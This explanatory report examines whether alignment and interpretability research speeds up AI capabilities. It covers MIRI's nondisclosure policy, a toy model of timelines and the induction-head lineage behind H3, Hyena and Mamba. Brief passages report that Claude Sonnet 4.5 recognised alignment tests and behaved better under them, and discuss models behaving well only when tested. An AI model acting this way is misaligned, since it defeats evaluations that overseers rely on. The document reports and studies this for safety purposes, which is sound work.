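# Capabilities spillover when AI alignment is treated as a science of learned cognition

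## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Capabilities spillover is a gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that results from research meant to keep them aimed at what people want. Many writers call it a "capabilities externality", after the economists' word for a side effect on people outside a transaction. The worry is greatest for research into how AI systems work inside. Some researchers think solving the safety problem depends most on explaining this. If they are right, the same explanation may also help people who simply want a stronger system, and may help them first.

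### How a network learns

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable strengths called weights, and passes the results on. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Engineers start with random ones, show the network an example, measure how wrong its output is, and nudge every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then they repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. In symbols, one step of training is

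$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where θ is the full list of weights, the loss 𝓛 is a number that measures the error, ∇𝓛 is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the nudge. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Robert Wiblin a version without symbols in a 2025 interview: training tells the algorithm to "be a bit more like this data point next time".

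A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly.

Along the way the network comes to *represent* things, meaning that some pattern of activity inside it goes along with some feature of the input, and later layers use that pattern. In a network that processes images, early layers may pick out edges and deeper layers may combine them into faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody programs these features in, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, have to look for them afterwards.

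A network *generalises* when it does well on inputs it never met in training. Two networks might both get every sum of two-digit numbers right, one because it has stored all the answers and the other because it has learned to add and carry. Their training scores would be identical, but testing them on three-digit sums would show the difference.

### Two properties of an AI system

A system's capabilities are what it is able to do across many tasks. Its alignment is the degree to which it aims at what its developers or users intend. For example, a model asked to make a failing program pass its tests may be equally able to fix the bug and to tamper with the tests. More capability makes both easier, but which one the model tries to do depends on its alignment.

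The distinction between capabilities and alignment is reasonably clear when applied to AI systems. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that it is less clear when people use it to classify research, because one discovery can change both a system's capabilities and its alignment.

### Alignment as a science

People know little about why trained networks behave as they do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call current understanding "primitive": engineers still rely on training methods found mostly by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. Researchers can record every weight and intermediate value of a network during training, but there are too many of them, interacting in too many ways, to explain what the network does.

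Some researchers conclude from this that alignment research is fundamentally the study of how trained networks learn, generalise and represent the world. This report calls that view the science-of-cognition framing. Ngo distinguishes engineering, which aims to make things work, from science, which aims to understand how they work, and holds that alignment mostly lacks the science. An engineer can train a model until it stops producing insults, but without a theory of what the training changed inside the model, the engineer can't say much about how it will act in untested situations.

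Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, sees the lack of a theory of cognition as a loss. In his account, AI used to be a science whose early researchers wanted such a theory, failed to find one, and gave way to engineers who built powerful systems without it. Soares considers the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI quite dim unless somebody revives the search. His history is open to challenge, since the early theorists had no working artificial minds to test their ideas on and today's researchers have plenty. But one can reject his view of the past and still accept his point about alignment.

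*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed recent case for the framing. It argues that patterns in the training data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that those structures determine how it generalises. Most current alignment methods, including RLHF, change only the data, or what amounts to the data, in the hope that the right behaviour will follow. Since two networks can give the same answers on the training data but compute them in different ways, good test scores don't show which one the developers have built.

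They add a piece of mathematics that makes the danger more specific. Suppose the data allow two solutions. *V* is the behaviour the developers intended, accurate but complex. *U* is a shortcut, simpler and slightly less accurate. In Bayesian inference, which weighs candidate solutions by how well they explain the data, singular learning theory gives the approximate log-odds in favour of the shortcut after *n* examples:

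$$\log \frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx c \log n - d\,n$$

Here *d* is how much worse the shortcut fits each example, on average, and *c* is how much more complex the intended solution is. The penalty for bad fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, *n*, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The shortcut therefore has the lower total penalty until *n*/log *n* reaches *c*/*d*, after which the intended solution does. With invented values of *c* = 50 and *d* = 0.1, the shortcut is favoured for roughly the first 4,200 examples. So too few examples can produce the wrong behaviour even when they perfectly single out the right one.

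Real training isn't Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer the result as a proof of concept. They rely on an experiment in which small transformers (the standard design for language models) learned to fit straight-line relationships. Training first approached a simpler solution and then settled on a more complex one, as the formula would suggest. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its examples. The experiment therefore supports the claim about the order in which solutions appear, but doesn't show that shortcuts in a large model would be misaligned.

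AI developers have got this far by tinkering, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that they may still need a theory, as the builders of steam engines did. Engineers built those by trial and error too, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. This is a good argument for a theory, but it also raises a worry, because thermodynamics explains what limits an engine's efficiency, and that helps people build more powerful engines. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about flight, where aerodynamic theory led to better aircraft. They want one theory of deep learning both to provide foundations for safety work and to deliver better performance from the same data and computing power.

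### The argument

The worry, then, can be set out in three steps:

1. Understanding a system makes it easier to improve.
2. On the science-of-cognition framing, nearly all understanding of neural networks counts as alignment work.
3. So alignment work, defined that way, will also advance capabilities.

Proponents of interpretability themselves say that understanding models helps people improve them, usually as a selling point. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, one of the field's founders, hoped that better tools for looking inside networks would replace trial and error with deliberate design; people would know why their models work "and how to improve them". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, defends the field partly by arguing that close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the relevance of different words,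 has already led to fundamental improvements. But hopes and selling points are weak evidence. The better test is to ask how knowledge of a network's insides would lead to a stronger network, and then whether it has: whether interpretability has produced better designs or training methods, whether scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power) served as a recipe for stronger models, and whether RLHF sped up AI.

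The claim that nearly all understanding counts as alignment work depends on where people draw the boundary of alignment work, and they could draw it elsewhere. Researchers might be able to distinguish alignment progress from capabilities progress by measurement, or by a tighter definition such as the one Ngo has proposed. If either works, they could keep the scientific ambition and drop the part of the science that mainly serves capabilities.

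The word "also" matters in the conclusion, because a finding can advance capabilities and still be well worth having if it does more for alignment, or if capabilities researchers would have made it themselves a few months later. Showing that spillover does net harm requires further claims about its size and timing, and about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who accepts all of those claims still has to decide what to do with a result that helps both alignment and capabilities.

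### From MIRI's silence to the disputes of 2023

MIRI faced that decision early. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares (2018) explained the policy with two analogies in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

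Interval arithmetic represents every number by a lower and an upper bound. It guarantees that rounding errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't make anything run faster. If alignment insights turn out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a network that does while hardly thinking about probability. Publishing alignment insights of this second kind could open new routes to stronger AI years later, and Soares saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind MIRI had.

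Some kinds of understanding make a system more trustworthy without making it more powerful. Interval arithmetic is one example.

Fear of spillover was just one of the reasons, and Soares was frank about the others. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and reported thinking more freely in closed rooms. Writing papers took time, and half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders anyway. The costs were real too: fewer chances to try out recruits, less feedback, a harder time raising money. Soares also conceded that the danger would shrink if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, since MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence anyone's capabilities work. No example of harm stood behind the policy. By Soares's own account, machine learning researchers weren't using MIRI's published theories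 at all. The policy was a precaution, taken by a group that was looking for an alternative to mainstream deep learning. (By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach; a reader of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, thinking it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem in time.)

Interpretability makes the worry more practical, because it studies the networks that companies are building. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) praised the field as some of the best incremental work that many people could do, and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would matter much for capabilities. But if it succeeded well enough to make a difference, Soares expected it to produce serious capability gains "before it saves us", and urged researchers to be ready to stop sharing their work publicly before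 then.

Soares expects that order because he sees a trained network as a mess of hacks and coincidences that happens to work. On this view, anyone who looks closely will find inefficiencies that are comparatively easy to fix, while finding out what the system is aiming at, and changing it, takes a much deeper understanding. Interpretability would therefore show what is wrong with an architecture before it showed how an AI is misdirected, and alignment would always be catching up. Soares offers this as a prediction. It could fail if the inefficiencies are as hard to find as the aims, or if trial and error removes them before interpretability reveals them.

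By then, other people had begun to argue about actual cases. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a dispute over whether the alignment researchers who developed RLHF had helped start a commercial race. A month later, a paper introduced H3, a language model design that could handle longer texts, and credited interpretability research for some of its inspiration. The paper on a follow-up design, Hyena, did the same. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) cited H3 as a real-world example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but doubted that either design would bring powerful AI much closer. That July, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) described "a growing number of researchers" who thought interpretability research was not entirely harmless.

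The vocabulary has not settled since. Two years after trying to repair the term "alignment research", Ngo listed it in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026) among the concepts so vague or confused that they make it hard to think clearly about advanced AI.

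## How would understanding a network make AI more capable, and when would that do net harm?

Knowing how a network works doesn't change the network unless someone acts on that knowledge. Only some ways of acting on it fit the usual picture, in which a researcher looks inside a model and spots a better design.

### Routes from understanding to capability

The usual picture, in which studying a network leads to a better design, fits some real cases. Positional encoding is a clear one. A transformer processes all the words of a text at once, so it needs an extra signal for their order. Early transformers used absolute positional encodings, which give every position its own label (first word, second word and so on). A model trained on texts of 2,000 words has had no practice with the label for word 10,000. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, researchers identified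 the limits of this scheme by carefully studying transformers and their learned representations, and then found better schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. The essay counts this work as interpretability only in a broad sense.

Debugging is a more ordinary use. Suppose an engineer has seven datasets and wants to find the one that teaches a network to add and carry rather than memorise sums. Without a way to look inside, the engineer has to train seven networks to the end and test each on longer sums. A tool that detects the carrying algorithm as it forms might identify the right dataset in the first few hours of each run. The engineer can then get through more experiments in a month, which helps a lot in a field that relies on trial and error, even without any new ideas about design.

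Understanding can also help engineers who never apply it to a particular model, because a better picture of how networks work leads to better guesses about what to try next. People who work on language models, for example, now borrow the idea of edges combining into faces from research on image networks. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate. Many machine learning reading lists include articles on interpretability, but a working engineer may learn more from a good guide to debugging code.

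Striking results also attract people to the field. A student drawn in by a beautiful paper on how a language model works internally may end up working on safety, or may use the same knowledge to try to build a better architecture. Capabilities researchers also switch to interpretability. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* counts this as a win, because the new work is clearly better for alignment and may be no worse for capabilities than their previous work.

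Alignment research can also make AI more capable by increasing a developer's revenue, even if it gives no insight into how to design better models. For example, a hospital might not let a model summarise patient notes because the model tends to agree with whatever the doctor seems to want. If an alignment team finds a way to stop this, the hospital might sign a contract, and the developer could spend the revenue on chips for a larger model. Almost anything that makes a model more dependable could have this effect, whether or not it came from studying the network's internals.

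The engineer who uses the knowledge might also be an AI. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* points out that researchers had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and that GPT-4 could write code. A model that could explain its own neurons and also program might improve itself quickly. Explaining neurons isn't enough for this, because learning that a neuron responds to times of day doesn't show anyone how to build a better network. But a system that could work out how to build one from such explanations would have every kind of knowledge described above, and could use it without waiting for people to read about it.

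Some of these gains would spread further than others. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* separates improvements within a paradigm, such as better training settings or small tweaks to an existing architecture, from more general discoveries, such as a new architecture or a scaling law. If a tool revealed that a model does badly on French contracts because it saw too few of them in training, adding more would help that one model. Working out how networks store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, might lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power, and every developer could use them.

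### How large could the gains be?

So far, the capability gains from interpretability seem to have been small. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major capabilities advance that would not have happened anyway. The commenter also warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as evidence that the technique is good. Investment by AI companies is weak evidence too, the commenter argued, because until a line of research has produced clear results, the decision to invest depends heavily on chance, such as what appeals to a company's research leaders or whether good engineers happen to be free.

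The lack of harm from interpretability so far could mean that the worry is overblown, but it could also mean that the tools have been too weak to do much of anything. A tool that could show exactly how a model comes to tell a lie could probably also show how it comes to make a mistake in chemistry. If both uses depend on the same insight, a tool's value for capabilities should grow roughly in proportion to its value for alignment. In that case, interpretability did no harm mostly because it did little at all, and researchers can't use that record to predict the effects of tools that work.

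The record on alignment fits this explanation fairly well, at least up to 2025. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written that August by a supporter of the field, concedes that interpretability had not come close to its goal of making AI safer. Its example is the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the sycophancy to any part of the network.

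A clean record is also weak evidence because most findings do nothing and a few do a great deal. If nine interpretability results each put safety a week further ahead of danger and a tenth set it back six months, the record would be spotless after nine results, but the net effect of all ten would be a loss of about four months. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one defender of interpretability more or less grants this, arguing that so few of the advances it inspires last that each case provides very little information, but that a single lasting one could matter a lot. In March 2024, after the designers of another efficient language model had cited interpretability as one of their inspirations, lawrencec wrote in *lawrencec's shortform* that an earlier argument that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the most advanced models now felt "substantially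 weaker".

Suppose that catching a model in deception requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2 did in 2019. This is far beyond anything interpretability has achieved. Anyone who could do it would know what each part of such a model is for, and so which parts are waste. There is probably plenty of waste, since developers arrived at current architectures largely by guessing and testing. If alignment does take this much understanding, it is hard to see how people could reach it without discovering large capability gains on the way.

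Making a model more efficient might require a different kind of understanding from making it safe. Someone who wants to know if a model will stay honest in a new situation has to find out what it has learned and how that generalises. Someone who wants to train the same model with half the computing power may find it more useful to know how error signals travel back through its layers, or how best to spread the calculations over a set of chips. Ordinary capabilities research would also probably improve efficiency with less effort, since a team that spent years taking a model apart could have spent them testing improvements. That gives a company in a hurry a good reason to skip interpretability. But safety researchers do the work anyway, and once they publish, the company can use their findings without having done the work itself.

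There is some evidence of a tradeoff between interpretability and capability. Researchers have tried to make networks easier to understand by splitting them into separate modules, forcing information through narrow bottlenecks, and pushing each internal unit to stand for a single thing, but these methods tend to reduce performance somewhat. There are exceptions, including one change to the transformer's internal units that made them easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. If the tradeoff usually holds, a good deal of interpretability research will produce models that nobody would choose for their capabilities.

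This reply covers only the case where a model is changed so that people can read it. A researcher can also study an existing model without changing it and use the lessons to build the next one. And where making a model readable does worsen its performance, the safety benefit shrinks too, since developers may refuse to accept the loss. Another commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* was ready to accept that, and proposed developing simpler, more transparent methods so unlike the leading neural networks that few of any gains would transfer to them. Someone replied that this was like building a very safe campfire next to someone building a huge bonfire.

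Some spillover might be welcome. If a discovery about superposition made models both more efficient and easier to understand, the world might be better off reaching a given level of capability that way than by scaling up an opaque model. But engineers don't have to keep models easy to understand. They can combine the improved component with others and adjust the result by trial and error until it is as hard to interpret as what it replaced. They would keep the extra capability, and interpretability researchers would have to start again on a bigger and more complicated network.

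### Research aimed at a model's values

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* has argued that researchers can choose topics that help alignment much more than capabilities, but that most interpretability researchers choose badly. The commenter reasons that people can use general findings for either purpose, but will mostly use them for capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than improving alignment and many more people are trying to do it. In the commenter's view, exploratory research, which tries to understand networks in general, makes this worse because it finds whatever is easiest to discover, and little of that has to do with alignment. The commenter expects research aimed only at understanding a model's values to be useful for alignment if it is useful at all.

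As evidence, the commenter pointed to Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which looks for the algorithms inside transformers in general. It seemed to underlie all the papers the commenter knew of that used interpretability to advance capabilities. By contrast, a group working on shard theory, which is about how training gives rise to values, took the targeted approach and produced activation additions. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on two contrasting prompts, such as a loving one and a hateful one, and records its internal activity on each. Subtracting the hateful recording from the loving one and adding the result to the model's activity on new text pushes the output towards the loving side. In 2023 the commenter knew of no other case in which interpretability had led to a new alignment method.

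That comparison covers two research groups, and other people in the discussion soon raised cases that don't fit it. Inference-time intervention, another way of steering a model by changing its internal activity, reportedly drew on a study, unrelated to values, of a network that had learned the board game Othello. Research that traced where language models store facts led to methods for editing them, which one person cited as an attempt to get from interpretability to alignment. Others objected that most exploratory researchers aren't trying to solve a particular problem in today's models, so it's unfair to blame them for not having solved one.

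Another commenter noticed a weak point in this reasoning. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, in which case one more adds little. If there are hardly any ways to align a model, one that works is worth a great deal. Having more capabilities researchers means that more people are ready to exploit a finding, but also that more people might have found it without help, in which case it speeds up progress very little.

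One drawback of targeting is that researchers can only aim at problems they already know about. A broad understanding of networks is more likely to help with unexpected ones. Research on a safety topic can also produce risky findings. One participant was particularly worried about studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The topic matters for safety because a model that knows when people are testing it can behave well only during tests. But the same findings might help somebody build models with much stronger situational awareness. The commenter's advice was to study *values*, and that choice probably matters because few capabilities researchers are trying to improve them. But even the commenter thought that some of the riskiest discoveries, such as the optimisation algorithms that may operate inside trained networks, might be necessary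 for alignment.

### When does spillover do net harm?

Judging whether a finding helps capabilities more than alignment requires a common unit. In *d0themath's shortform*, d0themath thinks the obvious choice is time, meaning how much sooner the finding brings adequate alignment and how much sooner it brings disaster. People rarely put numbers on this, though Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is an exception. d0themath complains that most people go by "vibes", which can be wrong. For example, people tend to call the release of a new open model a capabilities advance, but if companies already have stronger private models, the release doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities, and it gives alignment researchers something to work on. One reply warned that an open model may still bring careless or malicious users closer to capabilities that the leading companies keep behind safeguards.

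A toy model makes the comparison of times more exact. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Say that dangerous capability is *T*<sub>c</sub> years away and adequate alignment is *T*<sub>s</sub> years away. The margin is *T*<sub>c</sub> − *T*<sub>s</sub>, which is positive if alignment arrives first. A finding then shortens the wait for dangerous capability by a small fraction *x*, and the wait for alignment by a small fraction *y*. The margin changes by

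$$\Delta = y\,T_s - x\,T_c$$

Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away (*T*<sub>c</sub> = 10) and alignment is 12 years away (*T*<sub>s</sub> = 12), so alignment would arrive two years late. If a finding shortens both waits by 1%, alignment comes 0.12 years sooner and danger 0.10 years sooner, so the margin improves by 0.02 years, or about a week. If the finding shortens the wait for alignment by 1% but the wait for danger by 2%, the margin worsens by 0.08 years, or about a month. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees interpretability in a similar position to alignment in this example. He thinks it must hurry to be ready in time because AI as a whole is further ahead and advancing very quickly.

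The finding breaks even when *x*/*y* equals *T*<sub>s</sub>/*T*<sub>c</sub>, which is 1.2 here. It can speed up capabilities by a somewhat larger percentage than alignment and still improve the margin, because 1% of the longer wait for alignment is more time than 1% of the shorter wait for capabilities. The break-even ratio would be 2.4 if dangerous capability were five years away and 0.6 if it were twenty. This agrees with the critic of exploratory research, who said that solving superposition would do net harm if very powerful AI is far off and would look better the nearer that AI is.

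If a finding always speeds up capabilities by *k* times as much as alignment, then *x* = *ky* in the formula, and the margin changes by *y*(*T*<sub>s</sub> − *kT*<sub>c</sub>). Better tools increase *y*, which makes the effect larger, but whether it is a benefit or a harm depends on *k*. A history of tiny effects is weak evidence about *k*. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* predicts that serious capability gains will come first, which means *k* would start high and fall later, perhaps too late.

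A better margin doesn't always mean a better chance that alignment arrives first. Suppose danger is ten years away and alignment twelve, and a long run of findings, each shortening both waits by the same fraction, reduces them to five and six. The margin has improved from minus two years to minus one, but alignment still arrives second, as it always will if both waits shrink by equal fractions. People whose uncertainty about each date is proportional to the length of the wait ("ten years, but it could be five or twenty") should therefore look at the ratio of the two waits, which improves only if *y* is larger than *x*. Judged by the ratio, a finding with *x*/*y* of 1.1 does harm, although it improves the margin in years. The margin is the better measure if governments or companies might delay dangerous AI for some fixed period, since a gap of one year is easier to bridge than a gap of two.

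In the model, each finding is a permanent gain on both sides, which favours alignment if a new architecture can make old interpretability results useless. The model's biggest omission is that the two waits can depend on each other. Some alignment work can only be done on capable AI models, because weaker ones don't have the problem that needs solving. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the results of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in alignment tests were misleading, because the tests were measuring how well it could tell that it was being tested. A team found the pattern of internal activity that went with this awareness and subtracted it, much as in activation additions. That partly removed the problem, and Sonnet 4.5 then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers could only do this with a model that had severe test awareness. They can't study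 the far more capable models of the future directly, and Sonnet 4.5 was among the best substitutes they had.

Suppose models good enough for the crucial alignment work arrive in year 8, the work then takes four years, and dangerous models arrive in year 10 as before. Alignment is again two years late. Now suppose capabilities progress is 2% faster throughout, with no direct help to alignment. In the original model, this would worsen alignment's margin by 0.2 years. Here the useful models also arrive sooner, in year 7.84, so alignment is ready in year 11.84 and dangerous models arrive in year 9.8. The margin worsens by only 0.04 years, because the gap between the first useful models and the dangerous ones is that much shorter. If the speed-up stopped once the useful models had arrived, the margin wouldn't change, although governments and everyone else would have less time to prepare.

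## Has interpretability led to better model designs?

The best-documented case of interpretability leading to a new model design begins with a small mechanism that copies text. Researchers at Anthropic found it in 2021 while analyzing transformers with only one or two layers, hoping this kind of work would help with safety. A year later, a group based at Stanford used it to identify what an alternative to the transformer lacked. Several language models that companies released in 2025 and 2026 use designs related to that group's. It is harder to establish how much of this is due to interpretability.

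### A circuit that copies

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a report mentions "Dr Okafor" once, and the word "Dr" appears again some pages later. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next token, and a model can make that guess even if the name never appeared in its training data. It only has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

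In a transformer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and the head that carries out this rule is an induction head. When the model reaches the second "Dr", the induction head has to find "Okafor", but nothing about the token "Okafor" itself shows that it came after "Dr". A head in an earlier layer adds that information by copying information about each token into the next one. The induction head can then search for the token that followed "Dr", find "Okafor" and make the model more likely to output it. Because these two steps happen in different layers, transformers with a single layer don't develop induction heads.

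Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that this small circuit explains most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read to predict what comes next. They measured the ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning ability appeared at the same time. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the ability. Some of the heads also matched tokens that were similar rather than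 identical, which makes it more plausible that they do more than copy.

Olsson and colleagues call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that small transformers form several induction heads, some of them redundant, whose effects add up. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the mechanism in larger models is more complex but follows the same principle.

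Anthropic studied this for safety reasons. In-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after reading a long text, and an ability that appears suddenly in training could be dangerous. The results were also useful to people who wanted better architectures, whether or not anyone on the project did.

### The cost of attention

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares each token with every token before it. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of 10,000 tokens requires about 50 million, a hundred times as many.

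A state space model avoids the comparisons by keeping a running summary. In its simplest form, it updates the summary *x* whenever a new input *u* arrives, and computes its output *y* from the summary:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The summary has a fixed size, so producing the next token takes the same amount of work after ten pages as after one. For training, engineers can rewrite the calculation so that the amount of computation grows as *N* log *N* for a text of *N* tokens. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 then takes about 13 times as much computation instead of 100 times as much.

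The drawback is that the model has to keep or discard information before it reaches the text where that information is needed. A transformer can look back at "Okafor" in the earlier text, but a state space model can produce the name only if some trace of it survives in the summary. By 2022, state space models did well on audio and on measurements over time but lagged behind transformers on language.

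### From a diagnosis to a design

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a string of random tokens, and when it appears again at the end, the model has to recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember a token that followed a particular event or compare tokens across a text, and built a new layer, H3, to do both.

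The layer turns each token into a query *Q*, a key *K* and a value *V*, and combines them like this:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In the example, the inner state space model delays the keys by one step, so the key for "a" is still available when "2" arrives. Multiplying the delayed key by the value passes "2" to the part of the layer reserved for "a", where the outer state space model stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, its query releases the stored "2" and blocks the values stored for "b", "c" and "d".

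The one-step delay does the same job as the helper head in the induction circuit, which copies information from each token into the next. But the Stanford group says the arrangement came loosely from linear attention, an existing way to reduce the computation attention needs, so the design isn't simply a rebuilt induction circuit. The multiplications also resemble the gates in much older recurrent networks. The group cites the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, published about five years before anyone described induction heads.

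Interpretability's clearest contribution was a reason to take the toy tasks seriously. Many artificial tests separate one architecture from another, but most have no bearing on real text. Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve toy tasks of this sort accounts for most of what transformers learn from context, so it made sense to improve that ability first. Fu and colleagues also wrote that such research had "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages".

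The results on real text, from models with about 125 million parameters (weights), partly support this. The last column below gives each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Layer type | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
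| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 solved both tasks and closed most of the gap to the transformer. But of the two older designs, Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and better on real text. A model that fails these tasks is evidently missing something, but the scores don't track how good it is in general.

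A further experiment makes it harder to tell how much credit the toy tasks deserve. When Fu and colleagues put two ordinary attention layers back into H3, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, a full point better than the transformer. A similar hybrid of Gated State Spaces, which had scored barely above chance on the induction head task, reached 19.8. H3, the design based on the toy tasks, therefore beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points without attention but by only 0.2 when both had attention layers to handle recall. Other researchers had already tried combining attention with Gated State Spaces, independently of H3.

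The H3 hybrids also performed well at larger sizes. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid had a lower perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text, than GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data (5.4 against 5.7). On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 56.8% with no worked examples in the prompt, while two comparable transformers averaged 55.5% and 54.6%. All three models did slightly worse when the prompt included three examples, so SuperGLUE is a poor test of whether H3 improved in-context learning. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

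Some of H3's influence came from software unrelated to induction heads. State space models ran slowly on chips despite needing little computation in theory, and the same paper introduced FlashConv, a program that made better use of the hardware. It doubled the speed of an earlier state space model on a standard test of long inputs. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, describes FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later software of this kind.

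Michael Poli, Stefano Massaroli and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on H3, introduced Hyena in February 2023. Hyena generalised H3's alternation of memory and multiplication, and replaced the state space models with long filters generated by a small network. On recall and reasoning tasks with thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens, it beat state space models and similar designs by more than 50 percentage points. It matched a transformer's quality on ordinary text with 20% less training computation, and at 64,000 tokens its layers ran a hundred times as fast as optimised attention.

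Its acknowledgements, quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, state that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers. They cite the induction head paper and two papers on grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to generalise. Taken literally, this means the work depended on that research, but people write acknowledgements to be generous, and few authors have seriously considered whether they would have done the same work without it.

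### What became of these designs

Designs such as H3 and Hyena passed the toy tasks but still trailed attention on real text. *Zoology* (2023), by researchers from the same Stanford group, traced 82% of the remaining gap to recall. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled earlier material better than a Hyena-style model with 1.4 billion. The old tests required recalling one item at the end of a short string, while real text requires many recalls at unpredictable places. The researchers wrote a harder test with many queries, and in 2024 used it to develop Based, which combines linear attention with exact attention over a short stretch of recent text. The induction head had led them to focus on recall, but much of the later progress came from ordinary analysis of their own models' errors.

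Mamba, the best-known design in this family, came out in December 2023. H3 handles every token with the same fixed matrices, and *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* identifies this as the main limitation left in that generation of models. Mamba lets each token influence what the model stores and what it forgets. Its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, motivated the change with two toy tasks, one of which was the induction head task. A small Mamba trained on strings of 256 tokens solved that task on strings of a million tokens. On real text, a Mamba with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Dao had been one of H3's two lead authors, so the connection to the earlier work is direct. Gu had been developing state space models since before anyone described induction heads.

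In 2024 a team at NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters and found that pure Mamba still fell behind the transformer on tasks that require copying or learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks the team tried. AI21 Labs reported a similar result for its own hybrid, Jamba, and then found that some heads in its few attention layers behaved like induction heads. In this case the designers tried the hybrid first, and interpretability later helped explain why it worked.

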